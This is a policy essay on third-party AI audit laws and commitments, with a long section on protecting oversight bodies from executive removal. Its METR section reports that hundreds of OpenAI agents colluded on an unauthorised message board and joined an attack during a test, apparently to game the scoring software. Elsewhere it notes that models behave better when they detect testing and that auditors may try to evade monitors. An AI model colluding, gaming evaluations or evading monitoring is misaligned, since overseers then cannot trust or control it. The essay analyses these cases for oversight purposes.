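Two California laws enacted on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits but will not vet the auditors.

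Developers have also made commitments. Those that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have outside experts evaluate their riskiest models. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to "embed" outside evaluators, which means giving them roughly the access its own employees have. OpenAI said it would do the same.

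| Scheme | Must a developer take part? | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is large, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | An AI system's risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | The developer |
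| EU code of practice | Only if it signs | The developer | The model's systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House Accord | Only if it signs, and then on its honour | The developer | Whether the company's safeguards work | A committee of the company's board |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | The public, with redactions |

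### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In every row of the table, the developer chooses its own reviewer. To limit the conflict of interest this can create, the Illinois Act prohibits the developer and reviewer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule and lets auditors charge market rates.

These rules deal with bribes and shareholdings better than with repeat business. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious breach. The developer has to pay for this year's audit whatever the report contains, but it can hire another auditor next year. The auditor knows this, so the risk of losing the work could influence the report even if the developer never makes a threat.

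Selling other services to the same client makes the problem worse. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting and required the lead audit partner to change every five years.

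AB 1405 adopts some of this. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, and may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft extended that ban for 12 months afterwards, but the signed version does not, so an auditor can accept a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

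Government could also license auditors and let developers choose among them. DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do this, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but those with licences would still compete for developers' business. To remove that pressure, someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the auditor.

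### The Gujarat experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

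Researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system in which each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. The other plants carried on as before. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random fifth of the sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

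Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old one, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

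Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than how honest the individual auditors were. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment tested the changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so honest reporting had consequences.

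An auditor whom an AI developer picks and pays has the same conflict of interest as one hired by a Gujarati dye factory. But AI safeguards are harder to measure than pollution. Two technicians testing the same chimney should get about the same reading, which they can compare with a legal limit. Experts who examine a developer's safeguards against biological misuse may disagree in good faith about whether the safeguards are adequate, and further measurement will not resolve the disagreement.

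Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to rotate among them. Only a handful of AI developers are large enough for the Illinois Act to cover, and few organisations have the skills to audit them. If the state drew at random from three auditors, each developer would get the same ones again within a few years. A developer might also object that its auditor this year could be assigned to a rival next year.

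Illinois could still copy much of the system. Its Act already makes large developers pay a share of the state's administrative costs, so the legislature could have the audit fee collected the same way and let a state agency assign the auditor. This would give the state more control over the auditor, which creates new risks if the state is also a customer of the developer. A second team could repeat a random part of each audit, at least for questions with a factual answer, such as how many days a promised test lasted.

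### What standard the auditor applies

An auditor can assess whether a developer complies with its own safety framework or with a statute. These assessments produce separate findings, even though the Illinois Act connects them.

The Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it will secure unreleased models, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using models internally. In the earlier example, the company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before employees use a new model.

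| What the auditor finds | Followed its framework? | Obeyed the Illinois Act on this point? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had two weeks, and the framework covers all ten topics | Yes | Yes |
| Testers had three days | No | No, because the Act requires compliance with the framework |
| Testers had two weeks, but the framework omits internal use | Yes | No, because the Act requires that topic |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the audit covers the Act's framework requirements. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act. A clean audit would therefore not prove that a developer had obeyed the whole Act, and a developer that had hidden an incident could still pass.

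The auditor's conclusion on the statute is a private firm's opinion about the law and does not bind the developer, the state or a judge. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, and a court would then hear the developer's defence and decide what the Act means. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", but the Act requires compliance, so a judge could find a violation that the auditor thought minor. A judge could also reject an auditor's finding of a breach. In the EU, the Commission can first make a binding decision, which the courts can then review.

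This division makes sense because a developer that loses in court has had a hearing before a judge it did not hire, and it can appeal. The developer has neither protection if an auditor is mistaken, and the public has neither if an auditor is lenient. SB 813 takes the same view of private lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a recognised audit of the system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury could hear about the audit and still decide that the developer was careless.

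The standard can also be too vague to apply. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI safety. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised this concern in 2025 about an earlier version of AB 1405, writing that the field was still developing and that audits are expensive.

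A draft of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed version gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for the auditors, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. The White House Accord leaves standards to its signatories, who will meet regularly to agree on them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

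### What the auditor may see

Auditors learn different things from each kind of access. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its models do internally. Auditors can confirm from the policy document that the company promised this. In a private interview, an engineer may mention that one research team switched its monitor off in June because it slowed the work down. Auditors can check the logs to see what the model did that month, and with access to the model itself, they can try to evade the monitor.

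The Illinois Act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not mention interviews or the right to run a model, so a developer could argue that "materials" covers neither. The developer may also require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Some of these restrictions make sense because model secrets are valuable enough to steal, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

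AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is a modest remedy, but it stops a developer from presenting a partial review as a full one.

Under the EU code, developers should give some outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards after release, and let them read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But before release, a developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable in a new field, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to look hard.

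Anthropic has given outside evaluators the widest access so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

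The last exclusion could matter, because a model's design can affect how well its developer can monitor it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. METR also works with Anthropic on other projects, so the two have kept the embedded team's work separate even from the team's colleagues at METR.

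Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, which has the fullest access and publication rights similar to the second tier's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, is another evaluator.

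Negotiations over these terms were difficult. According to Reuters reporting carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, be open about what they withhold, and let evaluators publish promptly. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted text. OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessments by the end of September.

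### What the auditor tests

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. The most serious danger may come while a company is still using a model internally, and may depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual.

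Apollo evaluates models for developers and would like to become an embedded evaluator. Its argument still fits the facts of the break-in, because the attack took place during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to prove or disprove them. This gives the auditor something definite to test. If a developer claims that monitors cover every internal use of a model, the auditor can list all the uses and look for one without a monitor. But a developer may not make a claim about the thing that later goes wrong, so auditors also need the freedom to investigate areas the claims don't cover.

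Auditors also need enough people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure. METR also relies on an agreement with Anthropic rather than the legal powers that bank examiners have.

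A small team has to work from samples, which can miss rare problems just as tests of a model can. If one log entry in 10,000 shows a breach, an auditor who reads 300 entries at random has about a 97% chance of missing every breach. Auditors can search for suspicious words or have another model read the whole log, but then they need to know how often either method misses a breach.

### METR and OpenAI's agents

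METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows both the value and the limits of outside investigation. On 26 August 2026, six weeks after the attack, METR published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI published its own report the same day.

METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, while other accounts suggested they were after the test answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the answers would not have removed the goal METR described.

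To study this, METR needed the agents' messages and written reasoning, most of which OpenAI held. No law entitled METR to see them, so its access depended on what OpenAI agreed to show. Reviewing 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person 29 working weeks, so a brief investigation has to rely heavily on samples or software.

Investigators could not answer other questions with that kind of evidence. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, so any finding about the agents' motives has to be tentative. Investigators can't tell from a set of logs alone whether it is complete, and would have to search the company's systems directly to check. They also can't learn from the agents' messages what OpenAI's managers knew about earlier escapes, or whether employees followed the company's policies.

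California's lawsuit is largely about those last two questions. The state could use a subpoena, and it learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. METR had examined one attack, and even a good account of that attack could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework or obeyed a statute.

### What opinion the auditor gives

Accountants have standard terms for the strength of their opinions. "Reasonable assurance" means they have gathered enough evidence to state that a company's accounts are right in every important respect. "Limited assurance" means they have done less work and state only that they noticed nothing wrong. AI auditors have no such shared terms, so an auditor might report that "the developer complied" after a year inside the company or after two weeks of reading its documents.

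*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information. Higher levels give auditors more access and more time, so they depend less on the company's word. The fourth involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. Brundage and his colleagues treat the first level as a starting point for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

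The scale would be useful even if no developer got past the second level. In the earlier example, where one research team had switched off its monitor, a first-level audit might find no problem because the policy document was in order. Readers who knew the audit's level would know not to rely too heavily on the result.

SB 315 does not set a level of assurance. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The word "substantially" leaves much to the auditor's judgment. If a developer gave nine models the promised two weeks of testing and the tenth only three days, one auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might disagree because the tenth was by far the most capable. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information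 reviewed, so a careful reader could at least judge how thorough the audit was.

### Who reads the report and acts on it

Within 30 days of receiving the report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must explain the redactions where it can. It must also give officials access to the report on request, though the Act allows redactions then too. The attorney general might therefore have to begin an investigation or a lawsuit to read a redacted passage, even if that passage is needed to decide whether to begin one.

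The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, though ignoring them would look bad in the next audit and could help the attorney general in court if the same fault later caused a breach. The Act also does not punish auditors who write careless reports. California's AB 1405 is better on this point because the state can remove auditors from the register, after giving them a chance to respond, and can refer them for prosecution or other enforcement. It also bars auditing firms from retaliating against employees who report misconduct. But the audit report goes only to the developer, and no one is required to publish it.

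Under the White House Accord, an independent committee of the company's board reads the audit findings and must make sure that the company fixes the problems. The accord's text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, adds that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A board can act faster than a court and can stop a release, but it also has a duty to the company's shareholders, who may lose money if it stops one.

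New York City's law on hiring software shows how a duty to publish audits can fail. In 2024 Lucas Wright and his colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so outsiders could not tell whether the others had broken it. Compliance will be easier to check in Illinois, which has only a few large developers to watch. From 2027 they must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can check which of them have posted an audit.

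## Keeping the reviewing body independent of the executive

A private auditor may go easy on a developer because it wants next year's contract. A public reviewer faces similar pressure if the government under review can dismiss it, cut its budget or withhold files. US federal judges are the best protected, since the Constitution lets them serve for life and stops Congress from cutting their pay. But inspectors, oversight boards and regulators do much of the reviewing that never reaches a judge, and most have far weaker protection.

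A reviewing body's independence depends on eight conditions. The appointment process, limits on removal and a secure budget protect the reviewers. Their effectiveness depends on whether they can open inquiries, see the evidence, employ technical staff, publish their findings and give binding orders.

### Appointment

US law requires the president to choose inspectors general for their skill in fields such as auditing and law, "without regard to political affiliation". On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. That spring he nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a Republican who had lost his seat in Congress the previous November, as the replacement at the Department of Labor.

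The nominee may turn out to be a good inspector. But a court is unlikely to hear a complaint that a president ignored the rule about party, so Senate confirmation is in practice the only check, and it is weak when the president's party controls the Senate.

### The dismissed inspectors

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office would normally review the department's use of AI. Congress had tightened the rules in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors in his first term. A president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and what the statute, as quoted by Law&Crime, calls a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", but Trump gave neither for these dismissals.

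In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law. She refused to reinstate the inspectors because he could send Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. She put off their remaining claims until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss officials. Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector who had not joined the lawsuit, told Government Executive (2025) that the finding still mattered and that he hoped it would lead to stronger protection.

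He was right to want more than the 2022 rule, which requires a president to explain a dismissal but doesn't limit the reasons for it. Obeying it would have delayed Trump by only a month.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance. It has five seats and needs at least three members to conduct official business. Its members can read classified material, which has helped them expose abuses of surveillance powers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

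On 21 January 2025 the White House told the Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days or lose their jobs. One seat was already vacant, so their departure left a single member, the Republican Beth Williams. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts their allegation that the sole purpose of the removals was to deny the board a quorum and stop Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

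The statute does not say whether a president needs a reason to remove a member, but Judge Reggie Walton held that it implies one is required. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) described the board as independent and nonpartisan, and ordered the government to treat both men as members. Six weeks later a D.C. Circuit panel suspended his order. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the judges wrote that Congress must use very clear language to restrict a president's power of removal. They would infer a restriction only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyses and advises. They also held that the loss of the quorum did not justify reinstating the members during the appeal.

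The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit was considering removals at two boards. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported the Democrats' lawyer's argument that Congress had moved the privacy board out of the President's own office and deleted the clause in the original 2004 law under which members served "at the pleasure of the President". These changes seem a reasonable sign of what Congress wanted, but they fall short of the clear language the appeals judges had asked for.

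Even a win might not give the board a quorum. According to the dates in Walton's order, Felten's time in office ended in January 2026, while LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028. LeBlanc and Williams together would be one member short.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Both lawsuits waited for a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Since 1914 a statute had allowed presidents to remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

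On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on the president's power to remove Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members was unconstitutional. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. He reasoned that anyone who exercises that power must be removable at will.

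The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear a former National Labor Relations Board member's challenge to her removal, leaving in place a ruling that the president could dismiss her, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*.

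The White House reads the decision more broadly. In July it dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission, and a third resigned, which left nobody to lead the agency. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that an official cited *Slaughter* as authority. Yet that commission mainly guides states on running elections, which is quite different from the rule-making and lawsuits that Roberts relied on.

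The decision also affects AI developers directly, because the FTC can act against those that break their public promises. A president can now remove commissioners for investigating a developer he favours, or for declining to investigate one he dislikes.

### The case for presidential control

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single President. Most states at the time had weak governors who needed a council's consent to act, and some delegates in 1787 wanted a similar national council. The convention chose one person so that voters would know whom to blame.

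A president needs subordinates to run the government, and he cannot answer for people he cannot dismiss. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could remove the heads of the first departments. According to Roberts, it concluded that the Constitution had already given the President that power.

Roberts also doubted that protection from dismissal produces neutral experts, because officials who don't depend on the president tend to depend more on Congress. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenting justices, for this point. He added that the other side's argument would let Congress protect any official whenever that seems reasonable, so it could take the environmental agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

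This is a serious argument when applied to AI. Suppose voters elect a president who promised to use AI widely in defence, and a board appointed by his predecessor blocks it for six years. Voters who object can't vote the board's members out. A rule against dismissal would also protect any members who are lazy or too friendly with the agencies they watch.

### The reply

Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that the convention didn't debate it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She thought the majority had turned the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

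She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. On the same day, in a case about Lisa Cook, one of its governors, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection from removal because of its distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and says the Court faulted the administration for not letting Cook argue her case.

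Another reply to Roberts applies to bodies that review the executive itself. He relies on voters to punish a president who misuses power, but they can do so only if they find out. If an intelligence agency secretly used a model to sort Americans by religion, an inspector or a board member with access to classified files might be the only outsider who knew. A president who can dismiss that person before the report comes out controls the information that voters need to judge him. This reply is weak for the FTC, which mostly regulates companies, but much stronger for a board whose only job is to investigate and report.

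The Court left some room for a board of that kind. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore place an AI reviewer in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. But under a 1986 ruling, Congress may not give the power to execute the law to an official it can remove.

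In the United States, a reviewer outside the courts can usually have binding powers or protection from the president, but not both. A specialised tribunal might have both, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.

### "Complete independence" in Europe

EU law requires data protection authorities, which also police many government uses of AI, to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had breached this requirement by letting its state governments oversee the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany had argued that the authorities only needed to be independent of those companies. The court ruled that even a risk of political influence was too much, because an authority might adjust its decisions to please the government.

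The judges noted that a government may have its own interest in a company's data processing, for example as the company's customer. A ministry may have a similar interest when it buys a frontier model and also supervises the regulator investigating the model's developer.

Germany had also argued, much as Roberts did, that democracy requires officials to answer to ministers who answer to parliament. The court replied that a parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers in law and require it to report, and that judges can review its decisions. On this view, accountability does not require a power to dismiss officials at will.

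Two later rulings applied the test. In 2012 the court found against Austria, partly because the authority's staff belonged to the chancellor's office. In 2014 it found against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term almost three years early by replacing his office with a new authority. The judges reasoned that a government able to end a term early could make any commissioner obedient by threatening to do so. The commissioner did not get his job back, so even a strict rule can be enforced too late to help the person it protects.

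### The *Latombe* ruling

Companies can freely send personal data from the EU to another country only if that country protects it about as well as EU law does. In 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an arrangement with the United States, partly because the American official who handled complaints about surveillance was not independent. President Biden then created the Data Protection Review Court by executive order in 2022, but it is part of the Justice Department, not the judiciary.

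Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that a court created by the executive could not be independent of it. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules sufficiently protected the judges' independence because the attorney general may dismiss them only for cause, and neither he nor the intelligence agencies may interfere in their work. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that October.

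The General Court examined the arrangement as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved it. The court therefore did not consider the later dismissals at the privacy board, even though the board advises on the choice of judges and checks how the complaints system works. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, an interview with LeBlanc, covers the consequences of the dismissals for data transfers between Europe and America.

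This court would probably fail the test that Germany failed, because the attorney general appoints its judges and a president could abolish it by signing an order. Legally, though, a foreign system needs only "essentially equivalent" protection. The General Court gave great weight to the rule on dismissal, but that rule is less secure after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints.

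### Budget

A government that cannot dismiss a reviewer may still be able to stop paying for the reviewer's work. In October 2025 the White House budget office refused to release money for the council that supports the inspectors general. Many inspectors' websites went offline, including pages where staff could report wrongdoing. The office released part of the money after senators from the President's party complained.

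A legislature can reduce this risk by approving several years of funding at once and paying it directly to the reviewer. Secure funding matters more for reviewing AI than for reviewing most subjects, because engineers who can test a frontier model are expensive and will leave if their salaries are in doubt.

### Inquiries and access

A Dutch case shows why a reviewer should not have to wait for a complaint. The tax administration used a self-learning model to pick out risky childcare benefit applications, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents did not know about the model, so they could hardly complain about it. The data protection authority investigated on its own initiative, found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

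An investigator also needs a right to see the evidence. From 2010 the FBI withheld some wiretap, grand jury and credit records from the Justice Department's inspector general, and in 2015 the department's lawyers largely backed the FBI. Congress guaranteed inspectors general access to such records the following year. In 2019 the department's inspector general used the FBI's files to expose errors in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page.

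The Secretary of Defense may stop an inspector general's investigation that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges this necessary for national security, though he has to tell Congress. This exception could matter for military AI.

### Technical staff

The Dutch board that approves intelligence operations may have one member who isn't a lawyer, and that seat has gone to technical experts. One of them, the software developer Bert Hubert, joined in large part to assess the technical risks of hacking operations before they were approved. He resigned in 2022 over a bill that would end this advance check for some operations.

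The American privacy board lost similar expertise when the White House dismissed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. Without that expertise, a reviewer has to accept the agency's description of its own model. The agency can then mislead the reviewer without lying, because its own officials may not understand the model.

### Publication and binding orders

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of members of Parliament, but it needs the prime minister's clearance to publish. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in Britain. He cleared it on 13 December, the day after he won a general election, and the public could not read it until July 2020. Governments need to remove real secrets from such reports. If the reviewer could publish after a set deadline with disputed passages blacked out, those secrets would stay protected and a prime minister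 could not choose the publication date.

Publishing a reviewer's findings may not change anything if the reviewer cannot give orders. In January 2014 a 3–2 majority of the privacy board concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal and recommended ending it. The collection continued until November 2015, after Congress had changed the law. A binding decision would have ended it almost two years sooner. But two members of the board and several judges thought the programme was lawful, which is a fair argument for leaving the final decision to a court.

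### Approval in advance

Some intelligence work needs a reviewer's approval before it starts, which avoids having to order an agency to undo what it has done. In Britain, a minister and then a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve a surveillance warrant. In an emergency the agency can start at once, and the commissioner has three working days to decide. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to reconsider.

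The Dutch board, the TIB, has three members, at least two of whom are experienced former judges. If it finds a minister's permission unlawful, the permission lapses. The TIB assesses lawfulness for itself, whereas British commissioners apply the principles of judicial review to the minister's decision and so may leave the minister some room for judgment.

The British commissioners belong to an office that also inspects the agencies afterwards, so it can learn whether earlier warrants worked as promised. In the Netherlands, the TIB sees only the requests, and a separate committee inspects the operations. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks on cyber operations from the TIB to that committee, which can order an operation to stop. The law also gave ministers a right of appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

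In Britain, a 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles and public records. The government wanted it partly so that the agencies could train AI models on such data. A commissioner approves a category of datasets for up to a year, and the agency can then add individual datasets to it without asking again.

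The lighter procedure makes sense for an encyclopedia. It is riskier for a collection of public social media posts, since a model may infer a person's religion or health from posts that seem harmless individually. The commissioner approves the category of data, but the procedure does not require separate approval for a model the agency trains on that data.

### Five bodies compared

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Commission could therefore have political reasons to treat a developer leniently or harshly. The "complete independence" test does not apply to the AI Office.

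In the table, a body scores 0 if it does not meet a condition, 1 if it partly meets it and 2 if it largely meets it. The scores are rough, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Condition | US privacy board | Defense Department inspector general | British judicial commissioners | Dutch TIB | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Protection from removal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
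| Budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Security, out of 6** | **2** | **2** | **4** | **5** | **0** |
| Own inquiries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Access as of right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical staff | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Freedom to publish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Power to bind | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Powers, out of 10** | **5** | **6** | **9** | **6** | **9** |

The privacy board loses points for inquiries and publication because it has lacked a quorum. With five members, it would score 2 on both. The inspector general scores 0 on removal because a president can ignore the notice rule without consequence. It scores only 1 on inquiries because the Secretary can stop them.

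Removing a British commissioner normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But the prime minister appoints commissioners to renewable three-year terms, on the advice of senior judges and a minister, so one who wants another term has some reason not to displease the government. The Home Secretary, whose warrants they review, provides their staff and funding. The Dutch parliament nominates TIB members for six-year terms from a list that senior judges and the national ombudsman help to draw up.

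A single total score would be misleading because the AI Office would score higher than both American bodies, even though nothing in its legal position would stop the Commission from replacing its head during an investigation. The office would be a formidable reviewer if the Commission wanted a case against a developer to succeed.

### Signs that independence is failing

Vacancies are the easiest sign to check. One empty seat means little, but a government that leaves several seats empty and nominates nobody is probably content with less oversight.

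A lost quorum has more immediate effects. The labour board could not issue final decisions for almost a year after Trump dismissed one of its members, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control over an agency, because the Senate could stop the agency from acting by refusing to confirm his nominees. Such rules constrain a president who wants to use the agency, but they also let a president who dislikes oversight shut down a watchdog by dismissing enough members. A better rule for a watchdog would let the remaining members continue existing inquiries and publish the results.

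Outsiders cannot easily see when an agency refuses to give a reviewer access to files. Legislators can require the reviewer to report every refusal to them within a fixed time, along with the agency's reason. They should worry if a reviewer of secret AI programmes never reports a refusal, because it may have stopped asking for files the agency is likely to withhold. Outsiders can more easily keep track of unpublished reports if the reviewer announces when it starts an inquiry and when it sends a draft to the government.

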